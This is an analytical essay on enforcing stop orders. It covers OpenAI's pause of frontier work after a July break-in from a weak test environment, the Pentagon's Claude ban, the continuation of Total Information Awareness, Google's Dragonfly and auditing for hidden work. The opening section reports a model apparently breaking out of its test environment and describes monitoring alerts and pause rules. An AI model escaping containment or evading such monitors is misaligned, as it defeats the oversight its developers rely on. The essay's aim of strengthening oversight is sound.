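|---|---|
| Running frontier models with code execution or internet tools, in research clusters | Stopped after the July break-in, then resumed one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Stopped for two weeks |
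| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Stopped from 7 August until each workload met them, with safety and alignment work first in the queue |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued under stricter controls while the largest run was on hold |
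| Other research and customer products | Continued |

OpenAI's order was more precise than the president's. It separated training from running a model, and risky runs from harmless ones, so an engineer could tell which jobs to halt. Its condition for resuming also suited the reason for stopping. If the worry is that a model might break out of a weak test environment, the work should wait until the environment is stronger. A fixed date would have let risky work restart even if nobody had fixed anything.

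The drawback of a condition is that someone has to judge whether a workload has met it. OpenAI described the controls in general terms, such as stronger isolation and restricted network access, but did not publish the test each workload had to pass or name the person who cleared the workload. So an outsider could not have told on 20 August whether a given Astra run was a breach.

The posts also differ on what the two-week pause covered. The August post refers to reinforcement learning on the latest models "intended for deployment", while the September post refers to "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's. A run on a frontier model meant only for research might fit the September description but not the August one. None of the posts gives the pause's start or end date.

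Outsiders could see that OpenAI's products were still on sale, but they had only the company's word for the rest. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test what Astra could do, but testing a model's abilities does not show whether a training run is idle. Forlini noted that it was hard to say whether the new protections were adequate without the full technical report on the break-in, which OpenAI had not yet published. The public learned that the largest run had restarted four days after the event. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its own pause, but outsiders would have had difficulty detecting it if the company had.

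Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, an automatic alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a small standing stop order with a good default, because the teams are expected to stop the activity when they are unsure.

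The other rule is the safety policy, which Forlini says had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the critical level. With a commitment like this, the company doesn't have to argue about whether to stop when the results come in. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already rewriting the policy in August. Even if every change was an improvement, OpenAI could amend the rule it had to obey.

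### A model order

Suppose a housing association has built Lantern, a model that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent. An outside firm, Marlow, hosts the model, and the association's staff use the scores to decide whom to visit. A review finds that Lantern wrongly flags disabled tenants, and the chief executive decides that the association should not score tenants at all. Her order might read as follows.

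1. Activities. From 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 nobody may train, test, run or improve Lantern, or collect data for it, except as the wind-down and exemption clauses allow.
2. Successors. This order also covers any renamed, transferred or derived version of Lantern, any model trained on its weights or its outputs, and any other system that scores tenants on their risk of arrears.
3. Wind-down. Until 5 p.m. on 31 March 2027 the four people named in the annex may archive the code and return the rent office to its manual procedure. They may not retrain the model or add features. Scoring of new tenants ends on 8 March. Only I can extend these dates, in writing, with reasons and a copy to the board.
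4. Exemptions. The legal team may run the archived model on past cases, to answer complaints, until 30 June 2027. I will enter any further exemption in a register that the board can read, with the name of its holder, its purpose and its last day.
5. Materials. By 5 March the head of information security will take custody of all weights, checkpoints, code and training data, and will list every known copy. Anyone who wants to reuse a part for another purpose needs her written permission.
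6. Contractors. By 3 March the purchasing manager will send Marlow this order unaltered, with the association's standard reply form.
7. Restart. Only the board may restart this work, by a recorded vote, after reading a report from someone who did not work on Lantern.
8. Completion. By 14 April the head of internal audit will report to the board on the date each activity ended, the evidence for it, the exemptions still in force and anything unfinished.

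### Which gap each clause closes

Without the list of activities, the rent office could stop looking at the scores while the developers kept improving the model, and both could believe they had obeyed. The list includes testing because a team can do a lot of development and call it evaluation. Because a list can leave something out, the clause covers everything except what the order allows.

Successor clauses are harder to write, as the Claude order shows. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, after lawyers had questioned whether the broad version was legal. Even compliance with the narrower ban was hard to certify. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that firms might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

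The ban also left it unclear whether some derived work was covered. Parts of Maven rely on prompts and workflows that developers built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Palantir connects them to another company's model, someone has to decide whether software that Claude helped to write is still an Anthropic product. The Lantern order avoids this problem by basing its scope on the reason for the stop, which is the scoring. Lantern's address-cleaning code does no scoring, so the repairs department can ask to reuse it as salvage.

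Calendar dates close the loophole that Davies's second memo created. A period counted from a document's date restarts whenever someone reissues the document, and few people may notice. With a calendar date, anyone who wants more time has to ask for it openly. Ending new scoring early and banning retraining stop people from treating the wind-down as a month of normal work. But the deadline has to be realistic, so before she signs, the chief executive should ask the rent office how long it needs to go back to its manual procedure. If it needs ten weeks, a 30-day limit will lead to either a breach or repeated extensions.

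A fixed date suits Lantern because the chief executive wants the work to end for good. For a temporary safety pause, a condition like OpenAI's is better, as long as the order states the test, names who applies it and requires a dated record for each workload cleared.

Anyone entitled to read the exemption register could have used it to settle the question of the NSA and Mythos. An intelligence agency cannot publish such a list, but it can show one to the legislators who oversee it. Each exemption needs an end date, or it can continue after the reason for it has gone. If only one person can grant exemptions, as Davies could, the list stays complete, but requests may have to wait.

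Custody matters more to a developer than it did to the Pentagon. Anthropic owned Claude's weights, so the Pentagon was mainly giving up access to someone else's model. The housing association owns Lantern, and its staff could still have everything they need to continue the project after the order. The clause makes one person responsible for the copies and gives an auditor a list to check.

Sending contractors the unaltered order prevents the patchwork that Mayer Brown described. It also requires the order to be in writing, which the CIA's instruction to destroy its shellfish toxin was not. Naming a date prevents an order from sitting in an office for seven weeks.

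The restart clause deals with people who expect the stop order to be reversed. The official who expected a settlement with Anthropic had a reason to keep everything running, and some contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. The clause can make clear that a hint from a sympathetic manager is not permission to resume, and it gives the decision to restart to people who did not build the model, though it cannot change anyone's expectations about politics.

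The Pentagon's report that it had stopped using Claude was a single sentence from an unnamed official, answering a journalist's question. As quoted, it did not include the date use ended, whether any exemptions remained, or how many contractors had certified. Lantern's completion report has to cover the equivalent points, and the head of internal audit, who has no stake in the model, writes it. She can use signed staff statements as part of her evidence, but the order also asks her for the date each activity ended, which she can compare with Marlow's invoices and usage logs.

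## Closing budgets and contracts so the work cannot move to another office

People can continue working on a cancelled project as long as somebody pays them. The money may come from another department's budget or from a contract that nobody remembered to cancel. Total Information Awareness (TIA), the Pentagon's counter-terrorism data-mining programme, is one of the best publicly documented cases. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, but parts of it continued under new names at an office inside the National Security Agency.

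### A programme with several price tags

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran it. According to Sniffen, Poindexter hoped to predict attacks from the patterns that terrorists left in records such as airline bookings, visa applications and car rentals. His staff were building tools to search huge databases, translate foreign speech and text, and help analysts in different agencies work together. They planned to combine the tools in one prototype, which critics feared would invade privacy and put innocent people under suspicion.

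In November 2002 a senior Pentagon official put the cost of Total Information Awareness (TIA) at $10 million for the 2003 fiscal year, while other estimates exceeded $100 million. Belasco (2003), in *Total Information Awareness Programs*, explained the gap. The $10 million was for combining the tools. The office that ran TIA had sixteen research efforts, including TIA, which together came to $137.5 million, and some were older than the office. If Congress had cut only the item called TIA, about 93 per cent of the money would have remained.

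DARPA did not intend to operate the system itself. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes a test network with its main node at the Army's intelligence command. The NSA, the CIA and six other military bodies were taking part or planned to. Several agencies that could have taken over the work therefore knew about the tools before Congress closed the office running it.

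DARPA had already renamed the programme once. In May 2003 it changed "Total Information Awareness" to "Terrorism Information Awareness" to calm the public, keeping the abbreviation TIA. It made the change openly and did not move any money.

### What Congress prohibited and what it allowed

In February 2003 Congress threatened to stop funding Total Information Awareness unless the administration reported on the programme within 90 days. DARPA completed its report in May, but many legislators still worried about privacy. In September House and Senate negotiators agreed to end the programme. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had led the campaign against it, welcomed the decision in a press release, *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003).

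Congress put the ban in section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004, published as *108th Congress Public Law 87*. No agency could commit money from "this or any other Act" to the programme. The definition of the programme covered both its names, "any successor program" in any part of the federal government, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. Under that wording alone, nobody could have kept a component going by renaming it and moving it to another agency.

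As an exception, the same section authorises a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", funded from the intelligence agencies' budget and described in a classified annex. The agencies could deploy the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Those limits applied to deployment, so research could continue without them.

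The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) directed that Poindexter's office close immediately, but let DARPA keep four of its projects: one on early signs of disease outbreaks, two on wargaming, and one on processing speech and text in several languages. The report stated that these four were not components of TIA, but the Pentagon's inspector general counted three of them as part of the original programme.

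The inspector general also wrote that Congress had kept the four projects "for foreign intelligence". In the conference report, the foreign intelligence exception is unrelated to those projects, so the inspector general seems to have confused two parts of the order ten weeks after it became law.

### Basketball and Topsail

The new sponsor was the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office at NSA headquarters that funded research for all the intelligence agencies. Sniffen reported in 2004 that it employed eight technologists and had a secret budget. Congressional officials would not tell him which of Poindexter's projects had survived. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) identified two of the surviving projects from documents and unnamed intelligence sources.

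One was the prototype that tied the tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract to build it in late 2002. After Congress acted, Brian Sharkey, an executive at the firm, emailed subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them "continue much of our previous work" and that they would call "this new effort" Basketball. A colleague reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". A Pentagon record shows that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004.

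The other was Genoa II, which became Topsail. It was software to help teams of analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks. In October 2005 SAIC, the defence contractor that owned Hicks, won a $3.7 million contract for Topsail. By February 2006 Topsail was itself "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds", according to the Air Force laboratory that administered its contracts.

When the TIA prototype and Genoa II became Basketball and Topsail, the descriptions of the work hardly changed. The 2002 contract papers called the TIA prototype a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" for early warning and decisions, and the Pentagon's later record used the same words for Basketball. The announcement of the Topsail contract repeated the standard description of Genoa II almost word for word. A search of later contract records for "TIA" or "Genoa" would probably have missed both projects.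 An auditor can compare the closed project's statement of work with every contract signed since.

Shared contractors are a less reliable sign that work has moved. At least six of the companies and researchers on ARDA's own data-mining programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, had also worked for Poindexter. But ARDA awarded those contracts, worth $64 million, in September 2002, a year before the ban. The programme ran in parallel with TIA and would have existed whatever Congress did.

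The amount of work that survived is also easy to overstate. National Journal wrote that the funding of the key projects "remained intact", but the two contracts for which it gave values total $22.7 million, and Hicks had been working on the larger one for about a year before the ban. Other contractors lost money. Doug Lenat, president of the software company Cycorp, told Sniffen the closure had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in the company's budget.

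The project may have lost some of its safeguards in the move. National Journal suggested that ARDA might have dropped or scaled back the prototype's privacy protection technology. In December 2003 the inspector general recommended that the Pentagon assess the effect on privacy before any research of this kind continued. The law that requires such assessments exempts intelligence systems, so it did not require ARDA to make one.

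### Evasion or permission

At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and a former director of the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

The continuation of TIA looks like evasion, because Congress had banned successors in any agency, the projects had new names, a contractor was telling staff how to talk about the old one, and the country's most senior intelligence official could not say where the work had gone. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who tracked government secrecy, told Sniffen that the congressional action looked "like a shell game". *Secret Earmarks* (2006), a post on the law blog Balkinization, cited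 TIA as an apparent case of members of Congress funding a secret programme without overseeing it.

But Aftergood and Balkinization both complained about Congress, and the record supports them on that. The exception is in the published act. On 25 September 2003, the day the Senate approved the bill, Senator Daniel Inouye spoke openly about the surviving classified programmes, saying the negotiators had "agreed to allow this effort to continue" (Secrecy News, *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On*, 2003). *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Technology Review article in which people who had seen the classified annex said it preserved funding for TIA's components if they moved to other agencies.

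ARDA could fund Basketball and Topsail under the exception to the ban only if they fit the annex's description. Otherwise, it was paying for a banned successor. The projects match the public title of the authorised programme well, since one combined tools for processing and analysis and the other helped analysts collaborate. The evidence therefore better supports a permitted transfer, at least for 2004. The Topsail contract of October 2005 fell in a later fiscal year, and the 2004 act does not show what Congress had authorised by then.

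Wyden's question is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems. He may not have known the answer, or he may have learned it in secret and had few ways to raise it other than a public question.

On this reading, TIA is not a case of hidden continuation, because the order allowed the work to continue. Many members of Congress may still not have known the details. Listing each surviving component in the annex, with its contract number and new sponsor, would have reduced the confusion, and Congress may have done this.

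In the Department of Defense transcript *Secretary Rumsfeld Media Availability En Route to Chile* (2002), Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, recalled telling critics of the Office of Strategic Influence, "You can have the name", and said he had gone on doing everything that needed doing. The Pentagon had closed this information office that February after reports that it might plant false news abroad. Rumsfeld mentioned it as one of several earlier public alarms when a reporter asked him about Poindexter, whose work he said he knew little about. His remark was about that office, though it can sound like a confession that the Pentagon meant to keep TIA whatever Congress decided. He made it ten months before Congress closed TIA.

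He had also been open about his intentions for the earlier office. On the day he announced its closure, he said the department would carry on its legitimate information work "in a different office", but that disinformation would not be part of it, as the Department of Defense's *Defense Department News Briefing* (2002) records. The remark shows that a minister may close an office and think he has given up very little.

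### How Congress controls money between programmes

Four American controls make it harder to continue a cancelled project with public money, though all four are weaker when the budget is secret. They limit what officials may buy with an appropriation, how much money they may move, what new work they may start, and what they may withhold from auditors.

The oldest is a limit on purpose. Under a law that dates from 1809, agencies may spend an appropriation only on what Congress provided it for. The limit is tighter when Congress describes the purpose narrowly. The defence acts for 2003 did not mention TIA, and its money was part of a much larger research account. Congress usually states its wishes for individual projects in committee reports, which Belasco says officials treat as binding.

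For secret programmes, that detail is in classified annexes. Rudesill (2016), in *Classified Legislation*, counted 124 provisions over 36 years that could reasonably be read as giving such annexes legal force. Robert Litt, then the intelligence director's top lawyer, denied that the annexes to intelligence authorisation bills have this force, in a letter published in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI*. Whether or not the annexes are binding, outsiders cannot compare spending with a purpose that Congress has not published. Members of Congress can read the annexes in a secure room, but few do, according to Rudesill.

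The second control covers movements of money. A transfer moves money from one appropriation account to another, and a reprogramming moves it within an account (McGarry, 2020, *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*). Congress caps the Pentagon's transfers. The general limit for 2024 was $6 billion, and the White House budget office had to approve them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

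The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, a statement explaining the act, sets out the current rules for smaller movements. The Pentagon needs prior approval to move more than $15 million or 20 per cent of a procurement or research line (a single item in the budget tables), whichever is less. The limit is $8 million on a research line of $40 million, and $15 million on any line above $75 million. Movements into or out of a line are added together, so officials cannot avoid the rule by moving $5 million four times.

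The Army wanted limits of $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research. Appropriators refused in January, as Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported.

Even the present limits are too loose to stop a small project. An official could move $3.7 million, the value of the Topsail contract, into any research line of $18.5 million or more without prior approval, if no other money had moved that year. Congress can close this gap for a particular project by cutting it by name, which makes it an item of "special interest" with its own rules on prior approval. But no rule on moving money helps if the receiving office already has a large, vaguely described budget line and spends part of it on the cancelled work.

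Secrecy makes this control harder to check. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming and Transfer Action* of 17 July 2026 moved $23.8 million between lines that are all named "Classified Program", including $16.1 million from research to operation and maintenance. Officials certified that Congress had not previously denied any of the items, but classified the details. There is no sign that the money was connected to a cancelled project. But this is the certification that matters when a project has been cancelled, and only people with clearance can check it. Even they must decide whether a renamed item is the one Congress denied.

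The third control requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees before it uses reprogrammed money to begin a new programme. The sponsor of a moved project must therefore either report it as new or describe it as a continuation of earlier work, which may be the work the committees cancelled. Sharkey's email described Basketball as both. A sponsor can avoid this choice by presenting the work as part of a programme the receiving agency already runs. When the programme is classified, the notice goes only to people cleared to read it.

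Moving a project to an intelligence agency may move it out of auditors' reach. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, can sue an agency that withholds records, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Pentagon's inspector general audited Total Information Awareness (TIA), but the audit was meant to check whether the development contracts contained proper controls, not to follow the projects to their new sponsors.

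Much then depends on a small number of cleared legislators and staff, who can also fail. Balkinization cited Duke Cunningham, a congressman who used secret budget items to benefit himself and his associates. Rudesill proposes expiry dates for secret provisions, among other reforms. An expiry date would at least make someone decide again whether the work should continue.

### Closing a project's money in a company

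A company can copy most of these controls in its finance system, and its directors, unlike the public, can read all the accounts. The finance team should start by searching a year of payments for everything that supported the project, checking by supplier and type of work as well as by the project's name. As the TIA figures show, much of a project's cost may be recorded under headings that do not mention it.

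The next step is to close the project's cost centre to new charges on the date in the stop order. Wind-down still costs money, so finance should open a separate code for it, with a fixed budget and a closing date. If the old cost centre stays open for late invoices, nobody can tell a late invoice from new work.

Closing a cost centre may not cancel its purchase orders. A supplier with £60,000 left on an order still has instructions to deliver that much work, so finance should cancel the balance and ask the supplier to confirm the last day worked. Framework contracts, which let any department order services at agreed prices, are harder to deal with because the company may need to keep them for other purposes. The purchasing manager should check each new order under these contracts against the cancelled project's statement of work. The supplier can help by listing every order it has received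 from any part of the company since the project was stopped.

Cloud accounts can keep working after the project's budget and contracts are closed. A team may have prepaid credits, which it can use without producing a new invoice. It may also have charged an account to a company credit card, or be sharing one that another department pays for. Finance should find out who pays for each account the project used and who can authorise spending on it, then remove the project staff's authority to spend. It should not delete an account until whoever has custody of the data and models has dealt with its contents.

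The last check covers the teams that received the project's staff, suppliers or code. In an invented example, a housing association orders its staff in March 2027 to stop using Lantern, a rent-arrears model. The repairs department has permission to reuse Lantern's address-cleaning code and buys services from Marlow, the firm that hosted the model. In July the head of internal audit compares the department's spending in the last full quarter before the order with its spending in the first full quarter after the wind-down.

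| Repairs department spending | Oct–Dec 2026 | Apr–Jun 2027 | Increase | Increase that management approved | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow services | £12,000 | £31,000 | £19,000 | £4,000 | £15,000 |
| Cloud accounts | £6,000 | £15,000 | £9,000 | £2,000 | £7,000 |
| Contract developers | £20,000 | £38,000 | £18,000 | £18,000 | £0 |

The unexplained increase is £22,000, which would pay for about half of Lantern if it used to cost £40,000 a quarter. The developers account for the largest approved increase, and that may be legitimate, since people who leave a cancelled project have to appear on somebody's budget. The auditor should telephone about the Marlow figure. Marlow may have raised its prices, or there may be more repairs in spring, which she can check against the same quarter a year earlier. She should ask for an itemised invoice before she accuses anyone.

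This comparison has to wait for the new quarter's bills, so it cannot be part of the completion report due on 14 April. She should repeat it after a year, because a team that expects only one check can postpone its spending until afterwards. The comparison will also miss a receiving team that drops some of its own work to make room for Lantern, since the team's total spending may not change. To catch that, she has to ask what the department delivered for the money.

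## Reassigning staff and telling wrap-up work from continued development

The staff of a cancelled project usually move to other teams over several weeks, during which some still work on the old project with permission. People in other departments will find it hard to tell whether that work is closing the project or continuing it. Google employees had this problem in early 2019, after the company shelved Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would have censored subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest.

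### How Google shelved Dragonfly

Google put engineers to work on a prototype of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, in early 2017. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about it. Executives often avoided taking notes in high-level meetings, and managers discouraged the Dragonfly teams from talking to one another. Staff expected a launch between January and April 2019. In July 2018 Ben Gomes, the head of search, told engineers to get the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", because Google was still waiting for approval from Beijing.

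The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018, and employees, human rights groups and American politicians objected. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported that by December Google had shut down a data analysis system used to develop Dragonfly and moved several groups of engineers to other work. The shutdown followed a dispute over testing with real search queries from China. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Chinese search project ‘Dragonfly’ ends (for now)*.

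In mid-December Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives in charge, sent the team a confidential message, which The Intercept later obtained. He wrote that "currently we have no plans to launch" and that many people had left the project since July. Others had moved to "adjacent areas", such as improving how Google handled the Chinese language, which would also help users elsewhere. For 2019, managers had started to "align cost centers to better reflect what people are actually working on".

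Sources told The Intercept that managers had asked Dragonfly staff to finish their current tasks and then join other teams. Some went to search services for India, Indonesia, Russia, the Middle East and Brazil. The instruction was a weak stop order because it forbade nothing and set no deadline. An engineer still finishing a task in January therefore had permission to work on Dragonfly, and nobody has reported when that permission ended.

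### What the employees counted

Pichai and other executives would not rule out launching Dragonfly in future, so a group of employees who had not worked on the project began to monitor it. They tracked changes to the code for two smartphone apps, Maotai and Longfei, and shared their findings on an internal mailing list. They counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 across January and February. One source said the monthly number had varied between about 150 and 500 since August 2017. The group also found about 100 people still allocated to Dragonfly's cost centre.

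December's figure is at the top of the usual range, which fits either a team working as normal or one hurrying to finish before its members leave. Some of that month's changes must also have come before Sengupta's mid-December message. January and February average a little over 200 changes a month, less than half of December's figure. Wrap-up should produce a fall like that, but 200 is still within the usual range, so a smaller group could have been developing the apps at the pace of a quiet month. Separate figures for the two months would have helped to tell which was happening. A fall from 350 to 50 would probably mean the work was running out, whereas 200 in each month would be harder to explain as leftover work.

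The employees took the 100 people as a sign that Google was keeping a budget for more work. But Sengupta's message implies that the cost centres were already out of date in December, since managers were changing them to match the work people were doing. If those changes weren't finished until spring, someone working on search in Brazil could still have been assigned to Dragonfly's cost centre until then.

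Google sources who knew the project told The Intercept that the code changes might come from people wrapping up, and one of them still believed the project was dead. Gomes's instruction to leave the product ready to come off the shelf makes this explanation less reassuring. Engineers following it would fix faults, write instructions and get the tests to pass, and careful engineers do much the same when they archive code for good. A stop order should therefore tell staff whether to leave the project ready to restart.

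Google replied in March 2019 that "there's no work happening on Dragonfly" and that team members had moved to new projects (Matthews, *Google denies that it's continued work on a censored search engine*). In July Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly, and Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that" (transcript in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated”...* (BuzzFeed News) noted that this was the first public use of the word "terminated", and that Bhatia did not explicitly rule out working on tools for China in future. A spokesperson told Harding that Google had already announced in March that work had ceased (*Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*,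 2019).

The employees' figures stop at the end of February, so Google's statements in March and July could still be true even if it had developed the apps all winter. In December it had said only that it had no plans to launch. The public evidence does not establish that Google secretly continued the project, but its vagueness hurt the company. Several employees resigned partly over Dragonfly and how leaders had handled it. One of them, the engineer Colin McMillen, expected Google to try again in a year or two under a different code name.

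### Facts that would have settled it

Someone with access to the code could have learned more by reading the changes than by counting them. These are the most useful things to check:

| What to check | Typical of wrap-up | Typical of continued development |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the changes | Deletions, archiving, handover notes | New features, support for new devices |
| Trend | Falls to zero by a known date | Levels off, or rises again after a dip |
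| Reviewers | A shrinking group with permission to close the project | People who have officially left, or newcomers |
| Tasks | Staff close old tasks | Staff open new ones that run past the deadline |

The row on reviewers relies on a common practice in software companies, where a second engineer approves each change and the system records the approver. If a reviewer moved to the Brazil team in January and was still approving Dragonfly changes in March, an auditor should ask why.

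Every row has innocent exceptions. Engineers may delete old code because they are about to replace it. They may also add code to a product that is closing, for instance to fix a security fault before archiving it. In a large company, a tool that updates a shared component everywhere will also change code that nobody uses. New tasks are probably the best single sign of continued development, because somebody has to decide that there is future work to do. But "write the handover notes" is also a new task, so the auditor has to read the titles.

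### Putting numbers on the doubt

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to show the method, not an estimate of what Google did.

Suppose an auditor believes, before looking at any records, that 20 per cent of shelved projects secretly continue. She then learns that one project still has code changes within its usual range and people in its cost centre two months after its staff were due to move. She assumes she would see this in 80 per cent of projects that continue and 40 per cent of those only wrapping up.

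Out of 100 such projects, 20 continue, and 16 of those show the evidence. The other 80 are wrapping up, and 32 of those show it as well. So 48 projects show the evidence, and 16 of the 48 are continuing, which is one third. As a formula:

P(continuing | evidence) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

The evidence has raised her estimate of the chance of continued development from 20 to 33 per cent, so wrap-up is still twice as likely. She has good reason to ask for the list of changes, but not to accuse anybody. Her result also depends heavily on her starting estimate. The same evidence would move a colleague who began at 50 per cent to 67, and one who began at 5 per cent to just under 10. People who disagree about whether to trust the management can therefore still disagree after seeing the same figures.

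The auditor can learn much more from an afternoon reading the changes than from two months of counting them. Suppose she checks whether anyone has added new features since the deadline, and assumes that she would find some in 60 per cent of continuing projects but in only 5 per cent of those wrapping up. Of the 48 projects above, she would then find new features in 9.6 that are continuing and 1.6 that are wrapping up. Finding new features therefore raises the probability of continuation to 86 per cent, and finding none lowers it to 17 per cent.

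She should not count the same evidence twice. Code changes and a full cost centre may both result from a slow transfer of staff, so the example treats them as one piece of evidence. If she had treated them as two independent signals, each twice as likely if development had continued, she would have reached 50 per cent with no new information.

### Moving the team

A manager who closes a project has to decide whether to split up the team. Google sent at least some of the Dragonfly engineers to different search services. Splitting up a team makes the work harder to resume, because much of what the team knows is spread among its members. People who no longer share a manager or meetings also have fewer chances to restart it quietly.

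But splitting up a team has drawbacks. Its members may resent the move and resign. Those who stay take what they know into several departments, whose managers may not know what the stop order forbids, and an auditor has to check several teams instead of one. A team that stays together is easier to watch and can start useful work sooner, but it can also resume the old project under a new title. Governments that want to preserve a capability may keep the specialists together, as Iran did with some of its nuclear weapons staff.

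Whether to keep a team together should depend on why its project was stopped. If the project was too expensive, keeping a good team together does little harm. If the work was dangerous or unlawful, the manager should at least separate the few people who could together rebuild it. If the project is only paused, the organisation may need the same team later, so it can keep them together on other work and rely on closer checks.

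Whatever the manager chooses, each person needs a leaving date, and a new manager and cost centre from that date. In the Lantern example, work stops on 1 March 2027 and four named people have until 31 March to close the project down. Everyone else should move on 1 March, and the four should move on 1 April. Each of the four needs a list of what to hand over and to whom, because an engineer told only to "finish what you are doing" can always find something unfinished.

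Reassigned staff also need enough new work to fill their time. Sengupta said he wanted his staff to have "clear objectives", but the adjacent work he described was ambiguous. Better handling of Chinese helps users everywhere, but it would also improve a censored search engine in China. A manager can allow such work if the written objective defines its limits. For Dragonfly, the objective could have allowed general language work and excluded the blacklist and the two apps.

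Two checks, 30 and 90 days after the wind-down, would catch most mistakes. For Lantern, these fall on 30 April and 29 June. The intervals are based on judgement, not research. At 30 days, the auditor asks each new manager what the reassigned person is working on, and confirms that the cost centre has changed and that nobody has left Lantern tasks open. This is partly to correct the records while people still remember what happened, so that an out-of-date cost centre does not cause suspicion later.

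By the 90-day check, former team members should have produced some work in their new jobs. The auditor compares each person's work with their objective and looks for any changes to Lantern's code since 31 March. There should be none, so even one is worth a phone call. She should expect the legal team to have run the archived model, because its exemption lasts until 30 June.

### When one engineer can do a team's work

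Headcount used to be a fairly good guide to whether a large software project was still active. It is now less reliable because a single engineer can use AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write and test code.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, rewrote Bun in Rust. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and it had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the new version after 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

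GitHub did something similar when it migrated the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust, producing 800,000 lines of code (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's judgement that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and that a single developer had done most of it in a few months. Headlines about one engineer slightly overstated that person's role. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that Toub's teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, and that the migration took 14.5 weeks and about $120,000 in AI charges.

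Both projects suited agents unusually well, because the old program already worked and its tests could be run against the new one. Many cancelled projects have the same advantages, since the code exists, the tests may exist, and at least one person knows how everything fits together. One engineer using agents still cannot quietly repeat an expensive training run, but might well be able to keep developing a cancelled product's software.

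This makes an almost empty cost centre less reassuring. Assume again that a project has a 20 per cent chance of continuing, and that half of all projects in wrap-up are down to one person after two months. If only 5 per cent of continuing projects could manage with one person, finding only one person on a project would cut the probability that it is continuing to about 2 per cent. If agents let 30 per cent of continuing projects manage with one person, the probability would fall only to 13 per cent. These figures are again assumptions, but the direction of the effect is clear.

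Counts of code changes have also become harder to interpret. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 sets of changes in one day in October. That is more than twice what the Dragonfly apps received in their busiest months. Yet InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reported that GitHub's whole migration took only 128 sets of changes. Those averaged more than 6,000 lines each, while Sumner's port took 6,502 smaller ones. Because the count depends so heavily on how people divide their work into sets of changes, an auditor cannot infer much about effort from it.

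She can also learn less from the names of reviewers than she once could. At Microsoft, automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones. She should ask who started each agent, what instructions they gave it, and which account paid for it. The bill is useful evidence, but a small project's share may be hard to distinguish from a department's general spending on AI. She also can't assume that a department secretly running an old project will fall behind on its own work. GitHub kept releasing new versions of its product throughout the migration.

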